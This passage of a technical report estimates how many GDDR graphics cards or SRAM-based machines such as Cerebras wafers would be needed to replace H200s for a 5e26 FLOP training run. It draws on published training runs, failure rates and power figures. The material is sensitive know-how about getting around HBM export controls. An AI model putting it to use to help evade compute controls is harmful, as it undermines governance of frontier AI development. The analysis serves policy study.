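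Idle time and expert traffic together raise the number of RTX PRO 6000s needed to replace one H200 from 2.0 to between 2.4 and 3.1. The lower figure assumes that both clusters interleave and that PCIe runs at full speed. The higher figure assumes that only the H200s interleave and that the RTX cards slow each other down. If the H200 cluster's MFU is 40%, the RTX cluster's would be between 26% and 34%, and badly balanced stages could lower it further.

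Most of this loss comes from slow links and the large number of cards. By the same calculation, a purpose-built 4 nm chip with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory and links as fast as NVLink would lose only about 3% to 18%.

The RTX 5090's small memory causes a further loss. After storing weights and gradients, each pair of servers has 112 gigabytes left, but the first stages must hold about 400 gigabytes of activations for the micro-batches in progress. They would need to recompute nearly all of these activations, which increases the arithmetic by up to a third and repeats much of the expert traffic.

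The gap is wider against the newest HBM systems. In the racks that Fan and colleagues used, NVLink joins 72 GB300 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second each, about 14 times the one-way speed of a PCIe 5.0 slot. Each rack has 21 terabytes of HBM, so two racks could hold all the weights and gradients of the example model. A server of eight RTX PRO 6000s has only 0.77 terabytes of GDDR7. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 of the GB300s without a pipeline, and each GPU was only 2% slower than in a cluster a third of the size. In a separate comparison on up to 1,024 GPUs, their method was 27% to 31% faster than a well-tuned pipeline.

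Expert traffic benefits most from the rack. According to NVIDIA's Megatron Core report, this traffic takes about 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time when 64 GPUs in one rack share the experts, and 40% to 60% when 64 H100s in separate servers share them. Careful scheduling on the H100s hides nearly all of it, leaving less than 5% exposed. The transfers still occupy computing units and make the large matrix multiplications roughly 20% less efficient. A state with PCIe servers could copy these techniques, since NVIDIA has published the software.

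### Keeping the model in ordinary memory

Servers also have main memory, which the controls on HBM don't cover. Several recent systems keep the model state there and send each layer to the GPU only when it is needed. The GPU then needs room for only a few layers at a time, whatever the size of the model.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 with 1.5 terabytes of main memory. While the GPU works on one layer, the system loads the next and sends finished gradients back, and the server's ordinary processor runs the optimizer. How fast this is depends on the card:

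| GPU | Memory | Model size (parameters) | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | HBM2E | 7 billion | 128 | 41% |
| A100 | HBM2E | 32 billion | 114 | 37% |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 14 billion | 57 | 37% |
| RTX 3090 | GDDR6X | 14 billion | 30 | 21% |

The RTX 3090 has the least memory of the three, and its link had half the bandwidth. Yuan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy compared with conventional systems, but they tested this by fine-tuning existing 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, which is a much shorter job than training from scratch.

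*Horizon-LM*, from the same group, has a similar design and also reached 120 billion parameters on one H200. Yuan, Sun and Ye state that the design works at full speed only if moving the weights and gradients takes no longer than the arithmetic. This gives the same minimum as ZeRO stage 3, which for an RTX PRO 6000 is about 9,000 tokens per load of weights at 56 gigabytes per second. A single GPU can easily meet this, and MegaTrain processed about 160,000 tokens per step in one test. But 292,000 cards each processing that many would need a batch of 47 billion tokens, more than 150 times the generous limit assumed above. In the frontier example, each card's share of the batch is only about 1,000 tokens.

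Combining main memory with a pipeline avoids this problem, because each card then applies the same layer to many micro-batches before loading another. RoundPipe does this, and it gives each group of layers to the next GPU in turn rather than permanently to one, which also reduces the idle time caused by unequal stages. Luo, Gao and colleagues used it to fully train models of up to 32 billion parameters on one server with eight RTX 4090s, and it ran 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the best existing system on the same cards. It also reached at least 76% of the speed that the best existing systems achieved on eight A800s, which have HBM and NVLink.

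The 32-billion-parameter model used up to 752 gigabytes of main memory. RoundPipe's fastest mode also calculates each step with weights one update out of date. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found no harm from this, and their fully synchronized version was still 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast as the alternatives.

In the frontier example, a similar scheme could let each RTX PRO 6000 server handle several layers and so restore interleaving, although loading the weights would compete with expert traffic for PCIe slots. Nobody has shown this on thousands of cards. Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on up to 64 H100s. By keeping less-used data in main memory, they trained models on as few as half the GPUs that the state would otherwise have required, and each GPU kept more than 90% of its speed.

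### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the traffic between copies of the model. Each copy, or group of copies, trains independently for *H* steps. The groups then share their weight changes, and a second optimizer combines these into one update for all of them. This cuts total traffic between groups by a factor of *H*, but peak traffic stays the same because the groups still send everything at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, lowers the peak by sending a different part of the model at each of several steps.

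For the 10-trillion-parameter model, one full exchange of 16-bit numbers is 20 terabytes in each direction. A group that did this every 31-second step would need more than 5 terabits per second. If it exchanged only every 100 steps (*H* = 100) and spread the traffic evenly, it would need about 51 gigabits per second, a small fraction of the several terabits per second that Deng and colleagues give as typical between data centres. A state could therefore divide its run among many sites, each harder to find than one large cluster.

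DiLoCo doesn't make up for small memory, though, because it reduces only data-parallel traffic, which was already the easiest kind to hide behind computation. Pipeline and expert traffic stay the same, and each site still needs at least one complete copy of the model, which takes 800 RTX PRO 6000s in the example.

It may be more useful for dealing with failures, which become more frequent as the number of chips grows. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research let the groups run at their own pace, so that a broken chip stops only its own group. They simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, and calculated the share of chip time that goes into useful steps:

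| Chips | Ordinary data parallelism | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |

The first two rows are close to the H200 and RTX PRO 6000 clusters. Replacing each H200 with two cards would add another 10% to the penalty with ordinary data parallelism, but only 2% with independent groups.

The resulting model could be slightly worse, because the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges. The Google team found performance comparable to ordinary training for both dense models and mixtures of experts, but the real experiments behind that result used only on the order of a thousand chips. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo over the internet to train a 10-billion-parameter model, a thousandth the size of the example model.

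Newer variants reduce the waiting further. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during the run and communicates 27% less than DiLoCo in pretraining, with similar results. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) has the groups agree only approximately, which keeps the chips busier but can make training less stable.

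## Check the estimate against measured training runs

All the penalties so far are calculated from rated speeds and formulas. The best measurements for checking them come from two projects at Tsinghua University, both of which used GDDR graphics cards. One compared the cards' measured speed with that of HBM chips, and the other trained a small model from start to finish.

### 64 graphics cards against 32 A100s

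*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports training runs of Llama models on 64 RTX 4090s and on 32 A100s. The RTX 4090, the gaming card that preceded the 5090, has 24 gigabytes of GDDR memory and no NVLink. The RTX 4090 servers held eight cards each and had 100-gigabit network adapters, compared with 800 gigabits for the A100 servers.

Memory was the main obstacle, and MEPipe is a pipeline schedule that needs less of it. In an ordinary pipeline with eight stages, the first stage starts eight texts before the gradients of the first text come back, so it has to keep its activations for all eight. Together these take up as much memory as one text's activations across the whole model. MEPipe cuts each text into slices, such as four slices of 1,024 tokens. A language model's tokens depend only on earlier tokens, so the first stage can pass on one slice and begin the next, as long as it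 keeps the earlier slice's attention data. The backward pass starts once the text's last slice reaches the end of the pipeline. Each stage then alternates between backward and forward slices, freeing memory as it goes. With eight stages and four slices, the first stage holds about a third as many activations as in the ordinary pipeline.

Slicing also shrinks the pipeline bubble, because four slices act like four micro-batches. Each copy of the 13-billion-parameter model had 16 micro-batches per step, so the bubble formula gives 30% without slices and 10% with four. However, smaller multiplications run less efficiently, and cutting a text into eight slices slows each layer by 12.6%. Later slices also take longer, because their tokens must be compared with more earlier tokens. MEPipe fills the resulting gaps by calculating weight gradients, which no other stage needs, and this made the system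 9.4% faster.

| Model size (parameters) | 64 RTX 4090s (seconds per step) | 32 A100s (seconds per step) | RTX 4090s to replace one A100 | RTX 4090 MFU | A100 MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.17 | 3.22 | 1.97 | 68% | 71% |
| 13 billion | 5.85 | 6.13 | 1.91 | 70% | 71% |
| 34 billion | 17.04 | 16.17 | 2.11 | 62% | 69% |

Sun and colleagues report an MFU of 35% for the 13-billion-parameter model because they divide 116 TFLOP/s by a peak of 330. The RTX 4090 reaches 330 only when it adds up results in 16 bits. They used 32-bit addition, which the 4090, like the 5090, does at half speed, so the right peak is 165, which gives an MFU of 70%. That figure is slightly too high because the 116 TFLOP/s includes attention between each token and the tokens after it, which a language model ignores. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the cards did about 103 TFLOP/s, or 62% of peak, and the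 A100s reached 63%.

On peak speed alone, replacing an A100 would take 1.89 RTX 4090s. The measured ratios are 4%, 1% and 12% higher, and those differences are the total penalty for GDDR, small memory and slow links in this test. The roofline model predicts little or no bandwidth penalty here, since both chips have a balance point of about 160 FLOP per byte. Limited memory capacity did affect the largest model. Its weights, gradients and optimizer values left about 5 gigabytes per card for activations, so Sun and colleagues had to cut each text into 16 slices.

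A server of eight RTX 4090s cost about $30,000 in October 2024, a fifth of the price of an A100 server. Two RTX 4090s do the work of one A100, so the RTX 4090 cluster is 2.5 times as cost-effective.

The cards use more energy, though. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts and the A100 at 400:

energy ratio = 2 × 450 ÷ 400 = 2.25

The measured chip ratios give a figure between 2.1 and 2.4. Very little of this is due to GDDR, because the ratio would be about 1.1 if the RTX 4090 added in 32 bits at full speed within the same power limit. However, the RTX 4090 is made with a newer manufacturing process than the A100, which lowers the ratio.

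Rated power only approximates what the chips actually drew. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured almost 3,000 single-GPU training runs across six kinds of GPU and found that power rises linearly with MFU as long as arithmetic is the bottleneck. The two clusters had similar MFUs, which makes comparing their rated power fairer. But each kind of GPU has its own line, and even that line is off by about 10% unless the analyst fits it separately for each precision and batch size.

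Sun and colleagues did not train a model to completion, which is MEPipe's main weakness as evidence. They ran each test for 100 steps and averaged the last ten. They did imitate larger clusters by shrinking the batch. A batch of 128 texts gives each card as much work as it would have in a cluster of 512 cards, and a batch of 32 corresponds to 2,048 cards. Cutting the batch from 128 to 32 reduced each card's speed by roughly a quarter.

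### A complete model on 96 graphics cards

Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090s. The finished model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, on 15 benchmarks. The run took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours. They put its cost at about $6,900, using their own estimate of the hourly cost of a card and excluding experiments, failed runs and staff.

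| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Days | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| Copies of the model | 12 | 24 |
| Pipeline stages per copy | 2 | 4 |
| Layers in each stage | 18, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 1 |
| Speed per card (TFLOP/s) | 238 | 192 |
| MFU | 73% | 59% |

The MFU is calculated against a peak of 327 TFLOP/s, which lies between the card's FP8 and 16-bit ratings because FP8 multiplications made up 72% of the arithmetic and 16-bit operations the rest. In a separate test, FP8 made training 1.36 times as fast, compared with the 1.56 times that the ratings alone would give. The shortfall fits the earlier conclusion that chips spend more of their time waiting on memory when numbers are shorter. The coarser rounding was equivalent to losing only 2% of the compute.

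Luo and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism, consistent with the traffic estimates for PCIe, and used only data and pipeline parallelism. They placed each pipeline's stages on neighbouring cards in one server. Direct transfer between cards helped most among four cards attached to the same processor, where it raised the speed of gradient averaging from 16 to 46 gigabytes per second. The gain was smaller across all eight cards in the server because half the traffic had to pass between two processors.

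The fall from 73% to 59% is a good test of the pipeline formula. Luo and colleagues kept the batch at 1,536 texts while quadrupling the number of cards. If each micro-batch stayed at two texts, each copy of the model went from 64 micro-batches per step to 32 and from two pipeline stages to four. The bubble would then grow from 1.5% to 8.6%.

The stages were also less equal in the second phase. Puro-2B's output layer, which scores about 150,000 possible next tokens, runs in 16 bits and takes about as long as nine ordinary layers at the rated speeds. The last stage therefore had about ten layers' worth of work, against nine in the others. Together, the bubble and the uneven stages should slow each card by 13%, but the measured slowdown is 19%. Luo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the fixed overhead of each step and to gradient exchange, which probably explains most of the remaining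 gap.

### Larger clusters without HBM

The only well-documented run on more than 1,000 HBM-free devices used the processors of China's newest Sunway supercomputer rather than graphics cards. In *BaGuaLu* (2022), Ma, He and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models on 96,000 of these processors, which use ordinary DDR4 memory. A model with 14.5 trillion parameters ran at just over 1e18 FLOP per second, about 19% of the processors' rated 16-bit speed. They also showed that a model with 174 trillion parameters would fit in memory.

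These were short demonstrations, and at that speed a 5e26 run would take 16 years. The machine also has a custom network that a cluster of PCIe servers would lack. Still, BaGuaLu is the only direct evidence that about 100,000 devices without HBM can work on one model, though their efficiency was only 19%. Wenguang Chen of Tsinghua University is an author of BaGuaLu, MEPipe and Puro-2B, so confirmation from an unrelated group would be valuable.

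Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company, has built the largest known GDDR clusters intended for training. They use its MTT S4000, a GDDR6 card that Mujtaba describes in *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU*. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-made Moore Threads AI GPUs used for three billion parameter LLM training*, a cluster whose name means "thousand cards" trained a 3-billion-parameter model in 13.2 days without a fault. If 1,000 cards took part at 40% MFU, they did 4.6e22 FLOP, nearly three times as much as Puro-2B needed and enough to train a model of this size on about 2.5 trillion tokens. That is plausible, but the article doesn't give the number of cards used, so it can't be used to calculate MFU. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads can now scale to 10000 processors* describes an upgrade that lets the company connect 10,000 of these cards, but there is no report of a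 training run that used it.

The company's newer and much larger clusters use the MTT S5000, which probably has HBM. IT Home's *摩尔线程宣布完成Kimi K3适配* (2026) lists the chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth. That matches the A100's capacity and about 80% of its bandwidth, which is consistent with five HBM stacks. The same capacity would take 40 GDDR6 packages of 2 gigabytes each, far more than fit around an ordinary processor. Moore Threads has also developed its own HBM controller.

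If the S5000 does use HBM, several projects can't serve as evidence about training without it. TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026) reports that the company demonstrated training of a 236-billion-parameter mixture of experts on more than 25 trillion tokens. TMTPost's *摩尔线程：面向大模型训练的20000卡全功能GPU产品交付* reports that 20,000 S5000s were delivered to a single cluster, which the customer has switched on and will use mainly for training. Moore Threads and JD Cloud plan another cluster with 100,000 GPUs, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Counting these projects as HBM-free would wrongly suggest that the extrapolation problem is nearly solved, when the largest GDDR training run with a published MFU used 96 cards.

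### From 96 cards to several hundred thousand

Puro-2B took about 1.7e22 FLOP. The 5e26 target is about 30,000 times larger and would need at least 3,000 times as many cards. The crudest extrapolation is to assume that every fourfold increase in cards reduces each card's speed by another 19%, as it did for Puro-2B. At 292,000 RTX PRO 6000s, MFU would then be 17%.

That is probably too pessimistic, because Puro-2B's batch didn't grow with the cluster. The frontier example has a batch of 300 million tokens, almost 50 times Puro-2B's, and its steps take 31 seconds instead of 4, which leaves much more time to exchange gradients. HBM clusters also lose less than 19% when they grow, even with a fixed batch. *MegaScale* (2024) names communication as the major bottleneck, but reports that MFU fell only from 59.1% to 55.2% between 3,072 and 12,288 GPUs. However, those GPUs had NVLink, and 12,288 is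 a small fraction of the number in a frontier GDDR cluster.

A frontier model has much wider layers than Puro-2B's 2,048, which lowers the bandwidth penalty, but it also needs a far longer pipeline. The RTX PRO 6000 example has 100 stages, against four for Puro-2B and 16 for the largest MEPipe model, and each extra stage adds another point where uneven work can delay the others.

Perhaps the most important difference is that both Tsinghua projects trained dense models, while a frontier model is probably a mixture of experts, which can lower MFU. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000* claims an MFU above 60% for the dense Llama 3 70B and above 40% for a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model, on hardware with fast links between chips. Jiemian's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* repeats the two percentages for a cluster of about 10,000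 GPUs.

Slow networks make the loss worse. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that 1,024 GPUs were busy much less of the time with a mixture of experts than with a dense model. It attributes this to each server having only one network adapter, too little for the constant exchange of tokens between experts. The frontier example avoids this by keeping each layer's experts inside one server, but the tokens still cross PCIe, and no published test covers that arrangement at scale. Some of the loss would affect HBM chips too. The 40% assumed for the H200 comes from Llama 3.1, a dense model, so a mixture of experts may raise the chip count of both clusters without raising the penalty ratio as much.

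### Failures and restarts

Sun and colleagues estimate that failures would waste less than 5% of the time on 1,000 RTX 4090s. They start from a log of about one failure every 12 hours on 1,000 A100s and assume that recovery takes a few minutes. Meta had a better record with Llama 3.1, reporting 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or roughly one every two days per 1,000 chips. At these two rates, and with a plausible 28% MFU for the GDDR cards, a 100-day run at 5e26 FLOP would have this many failures:

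| Cluster | Chips | Failures per day, Meta's rate | Failures per day, A100 log |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 146,000 | 69 | 292 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 410,000 | 194 | 820 |
| RTX 5090 | 987,000 | 467 | 1,970 |

If every failure stopped the whole cluster for three minutes, the H200s would lose 14% of the day at Meta's rate and the RTX PRO 6000s would lose 40%. At the higher rate, the RTX PRO 6000s would never finish recovering. Instead of a simple restart, a GDDR cluster of this size needs spare servers that take over within seconds, or the independent groups that kept 96% of chip time useful in a simulation of 300,000 chips by Google's researchers.

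No one knows whether graphics cards would fail more or less often than Meta's chips. Graphics cards have no HBM to break, but Meta attributed only 72 of its 419 interruptions to HBM, so removing that cause would cut the total by about a sixth. Luo and colleagues note that data-centre GPUs are generally expected to be more stable. Their own run was too small to test this, because it amounted to about 940 card-days, too few to expect even one failure at Meta's rate.

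The Moore Threads run would be more informative if its details were public. A thousand cards running for 13.2 days should have about six failures at Meta's rate and 26 at the higher one. If the run had none, the cards were remarkably reliable, the cluster was smaller than its name implies, or the definition of a fault was narrow.

### A range for a frontier GDDR cluster

The MFU to use for a large cluster of RTX PRO 6000s or similar cards depends on what fraction of the H200's 40% they can achieve. MEPipe's cards kept about 90% of the A100s' MFU on the largest model. The calculation for the frontier example gave a lower fraction, 65% to 85%, mostly because of the longer pipeline and the traffic between experts. The calculated range deserves more weight because it accounts for problems that a small dense model avoids, and because the same pipeline formula explained much of Puro-2B's slowdown.

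| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU before extra failures | 26% | 30% | 36% |
| Share left after extra failures | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| MFU to use | 20% | 28% | 35% |
| RTX PRO 6000s for 5e26 FLOP in 100 days | 574,000 | 410,000 | 328,000 |
| Cards to replace one H200 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The failure row counts only what the GDDR cluster loses beyond the H200 cluster, because the 40% baseline ignores failures.

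- **Low, 20%.** The H200s can interleave their pipeline stages and the graphics cards can't, PCIe traffic runs at the slower measured speed, and both clusters use ordinary data parallelism. BaGuaLu's 19% and the crude extrapolation's 17% are both close to this, so it is a realistic bad outcome, and a first attempt could do worse.
- **Central, 28%.** Engineers solve about half of the interleaving and PCIe problems and recover from most failures quickly. This takes good software but nothing that researchers haven't already shown on smaller clusters.
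- **High, 35%.** The cluster keeps as much of the HBM chips' efficiency as MEPipe's 34-billion-parameter model did, and independent groups contain nearly all failures. A state would probably need several large practice runs to get here.

These percentages are shares of peak dense 16-bit throughput with 32-bit accumulation. RTX 5090s belong in the lower half of the range because of their small memory. A purpose-built GDDR chip with fast links belongs in the upper half and could exceed the range.

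## Estimate the penalty for SRAM-based machines

Unlike graphics cards, machines built around SRAM have memory far faster than HBM, but they have so little of it that most of the model has to be stored elsewhere.

The largest such chip is the WSE-3, which the US company Cerebras makes from a whole silicon wafer. It has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, over 4,000 times the H200's. Its balance point is about 0.74 FLOP per byte, compared with 206 for the H200, so even rescaling activations, at one or two FLOP per byte, isn't limited by memory bandwidth.

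But 44 gigabytes is less than a third of an H200's memory. The 160 terabytes of state for the 10-trillion-parameter example model would fill 3,600 wafers. A designer can either keep the model in ordinary DRAM outside the chip and send it in piece by piece, as Cerebras does for training, or spread it over a very large number of chips, as Groq does for running models. In both cases, the chip's external connection replaces memory bandwidth as the main limit.

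### The wafer's dense speed

Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s at 16 bits for the WSE-3. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in *Cerebras* that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. They put the dense peak, with no multiplications skipped, at 15.6 PFLOP/s. xpu.pub (2024) puts the speedup from sparsity at ten times, not eight, which would make the dense peak 12.5 PFLOP/s.

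Two checks support the figure of 15.6 PFLOP/s. First, Gwennap reports in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* that the previous chip, the WSE-2, runs at 7.5 PFLOP/s, and Cerebras (2024) says the WSE-3 is twice as fast, which gives about 15 PFLOP/s. The second check is the clock speed each figure would require. The WSE-3 has 900,000 cores, each of which can do eight multiplications and eight additions per clock cycle, so the whole wafer can do 14.4 million FLOP per cycle. At that rate, 15.6 PFLOP/s requires a clock speed of 1.1 gigahertz, which the WSE-2's figures also imply, while 125 PFLOP/s would require 8.7 gigahertz, far beyond any commercial processor.

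Cerebras chips can skip zeros wherever they occur, while Nvidia chips can skip them only in a fixed pattern, so sparsity might speed up training on Cerebras hardware. *Jais 2*, discussed below, describes a model designed so that many activations are exactly zero. But an eightfold gain would require seven eighths of all multiplications to involve a zero, so the dense figure is the right one to use.

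Using dense instead of sparse peak speeds reverses the comparison with HBM chips. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse peaks to calculate that a CS-3, the system built around one WSE-3, needs 0.54 times as much power as H100s with the same total speed. The dense peak is half the sparse peak for the H100 but one-eighth for the CS-3, so using dense peaks raises the ratio to about 2.2.

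### Streaming the weights

Cerebras calls its training method weight streaming. It uses two extra pieces of equipment: MemoryX, a group of ordinary servers with DRAM and flash storage, and SwarmX, a network that copies data to all the wafers and adds up what they send back. One training step works like this:

1. MemoryX sends out the weights of the first layer, and SwarmX delivers a copy to every wafer.
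2. Each wafer applies those weights to its own share of the batch. It keeps the activations and discards the weights, and the next layer's weights take their place.
3. After the last layer, the weights arrive again in reverse order. Each wafer calculates its gradients and sends them out, and SwarmX adds them together on the way.
4. MemoryX runs the optimizer and stores the new weights.

This is pure data parallelism, as *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes it, so there is no pipeline bubble or tensor-parallel traffic. No part of the system needs HBM, and the model can be as large as the outside memory, which Cerebras lists in MemoryX configurations of up to 1,200 terabytes.

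The weak point is the wafer's connection to the outside, which carries only 150 gigabytes per second each way. Xie and colleagues trace this to the manufacturing method. The factory prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer, so adding connections at the edge would also add them in the middle, where they would waste space.

A wafer must therefore do a lot of arithmetic with each weight it receives. As with ZeRO stage 3, the minimum number of tokens is the useful speed divided by the connection bandwidth, or 42,000 per wafer at 40% MFU. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool, gives almost the same number for running a finished model, but only because it overstates both speed and bandwidth eightfold. Its result implies that it uses the sparse peak, and it assumes a connection of 1.2 terabytes per second, when the wafer's real limit is 1.2 terabits. Its estimate of 139,000 tokens per second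 for a 180-billion-parameter model depends on the peak but not the bandwidth, so it should be about 17,000.

Multiplying the tokens per wafer by the number of wafers gives the smallest batch that keeps them all busy. Useful speed cancels out:

smallest batch = training compute ÷ (length of run × connection bandwidth)

For 5e26 FLOP in 100 days, that is 386 million tokens, compared with the 300 million assumed for the frontier example. For a dense model, the shortfall makes the run only about 10% longer, because it slows the forward pass but not the backward pass, which does twice as much arithmetic with each delivery of weights.

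A dense model as wide and deep as the frontier example would also need more room for activations. Storing just the input to each of its 100 layers takes 5.7 megabytes per token, so a wafer could hold these inputs for fewer than 8,000 tokens. Moving them to outside memory and back would solve the problem and add only about 4% to the traffic.

A mixture of experts is much harder to stream. The example model uses 1 trillion parameters per token, but the tokens on each wafer will together use nearly all 10 trillion. Each wafer must receive 20 terabytes twice per step, which takes 267 seconds, but the whole step should take only 31 seconds. Adding wafers doesn't help, because each one needs its own copy of the weights.

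Splitting each layer's experts among ten wafers would cut the time spent moving weights to 27 seconds. But the wafers would then have to exchange tokens over the same connection, which could take another 36 seconds, so the step would still take about twice as long as it should. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, think the delay and limited bandwidth between wafers rule out this kind of splitting even on the company's newest system, though they are discussing running models, not training them.

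A state that trained on these machines would probably choose a dense model, or one with far fewer experts. That model might need more compute to reach the same capability, and a penalty ratio at equal FLOP doesn't include this extra compute.

### What Cerebras systems have trained

*Jais 2* (2026) documents the best example, a dense Arabic and English model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers, including Cerebras, trained it from scratch on about 2.2 trillion tokens using up to 64 CS-2 systems, each with one WSE-2. The training run used about 9e23 FLOP, more than 50 times the compute of Puro-2B but about 540 times less than the 5e26 target.

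*Jais 2* reports that 64 systems were close to 64 times as fast as one. Each system had many tokens to process at a time, which helps explain this. In the later phase of training, each batch had 1,920 texts of 8,192 tokens, or 246,000 tokens per system. In a frontier run with 9,000 wafers and a batch of 300 million tokens, each wafer would get only about 32,000, so near-perfect scaling at 64 systems is weak evidence that 9,000 would scale as well.

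The project still used HBM for the last stage of reinforcement learning, which ran on A100s and H100s. Its account of the hardware gives no run time or MFU, but at 40% MFU, 64 systems would have needed 56 days.

Independent measurements of utilization cover only tiny models. In *DABench-LLM*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to about 500 million parameters on a WSE-2. They report a best speed of about 330 TFLOP/s and an efficiency of about 20%, but 330 TFLOP/s is only 4% of Gwennap's peak figure of 7,500. They describe the estimate as approximate and based partly on data from before the program ran. In another test, switching a small GPT-2 model to weight streaming cut its speed by about 20%.

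Small models leave much of the wafer idle, so 4% is probably far too low for a frontier model. A range of 20% to 40% seems reasonable for a large dense model, though nobody has published a measurement to support it. HBM chips don't always reach 40% either. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 20% to 33% for a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia GH200s, which contain an H100-type processor. However, a power cap kept those chips below their rated speed.

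### Systems and megawatts for 5e26 FLOP

The WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts. For a 100-day run:

| Peak used (PFLOP/s) | MFU | CS-3 systems | Power (megawatts) | Power ratio to H200 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (sparse) | 40% | 1,160 | 29 | 0.3 |
| 15.6 (dense) | 40% | 9,260 | 231 | 2.3 |
| 15.6 (dense) | 30% | 12,300 | 309 | 3.0 |
| 15.6 (dense) | 20% | 18,500 | 463 | 4.5 |
| 12.5 (dense, if the multiple is ten) | 40% | 11,600 | 289 | 2.8 |

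Using the sparse peak would lead an analyst to conclude that Cerebras systems need less than a third of the H200s' power, when they actually need more than twice as much as the H200s. The power figures leave out MemoryX, the network and the cooling plant. Golden and colleagues measured a CS-3 drawing 80% of its rated power while idle, so a low MFU wouldn't reduce the power figures much.

Cerebras designed its clusters for up to 2,048 CS-3s, less than a quarter of what the run needs even at 40% MFU. In its May 2026 share prospectus, Cerebras reported more than 100 exaflops of total deployed computing. If it counted sparse operations, as it usually does, that equals about 800 CS-3s.

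Production is growing quickly, though. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity by 2028. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, that would be 30,000 wafers, more than enough for this run. OpenAI wants them for running trained models, the task that suits them best.

The newer CS-4 runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed and fits three wafers in a rack that draws 125 to 135 kilowatts. Sacra, an investment research site, says deliveries began in the third quarter of 2026 and gives the marketed speed as 750 PFLOP/s per rack. The dense peak is about 94 PFLOP/s per rack. At 40% MFU the run would need 4,600 wafers in 1,540 racks and about 200 megawatts, so doubling the clock speed halves the number of wafers but saves only 13% of the power. External bandwidth also doubles, which halves the smallest batch to 193 million tokens.

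### Rollouts favour SRAM

Cerebras reports 2,457 tokens per second for a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, a 16,000-token answer from the rollout example would take 6.5 seconds, compared with 3.4 minutes on H200s and 32 minutes on the LPDDR chip. A run that had to wait for its longest answers would gain a lot from a few such systems.

The memory needed for many simultaneous answers limits how far this goes. At the halfway point, the 128 answers and the model's weights took up 484 gigabytes, which would fill 11 wafers drawing 275 kilowatts. The eight H200s can hold the same data with memory left over, and they draw less than 6 kilowatts. Larger models need many more wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 40 systems to serve 256 requests with its full context of a million tokens.

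### Groq, Graphcore, SambaNova and Dojo

| Machine | Built for training? | Avoids HBM throughout? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | Yes | Yes | Now used mainly to run models; the CS-4 can work alongside HBM chips |
| Groq's first chip | No | Yes | Nvidia licensed the design and hired much of the staff in December 2025 |
| Graphcore Bow | Yes | Yes | SoftBank bought the company in 2024 |
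| SambaNova SN30 | Yes | Yes | The next generation, the SN40, added HBM |
| Tesla Dojo | Yes | No | Tesla closed the project in August 2025; Elon Musk announced a restart in January 2026 |

Groq's first chip has 0.23 gigabytes of SRAM, no external memory of its own and a peak of 188 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Holding the training state of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bytes per parameter, would take nearly 4,900 chips. At 40% MFU, the 5e26 run needs 770,000 chips to do the arithmetic. Their combined SRAM is 177 terabytes, barely enough for one copy of the frontier example's state, with little left for activations. Every chip would therefore have to work on the same copy, which would require an enormous amount of communication within each layer.

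Software would be another obstacle. Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half of coordination with Groq to get a Llama model running on nine racks, and even then they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. Groq's newer chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, but Nvidia is marketing it for use alongside GPUs that have HBM.

**Graphcore** came closer to a practical training machine. Four of its processors share 256 gigabytes of ordinary DDR memory, and each keeps its working data in SRAM. Hu and colleagues measured up to 143 TFLOP/s per processor, or 41% of peak, the best utilization of the three kinds of SRAM machine they tested. At that speed, the 5e26 run would need about 405,000 processors, almost the same as the central estimate for RTX PRO 6000s. But the test model had only a few layers, and training ran out of memory at ten layers, or about 70 million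 parameters.

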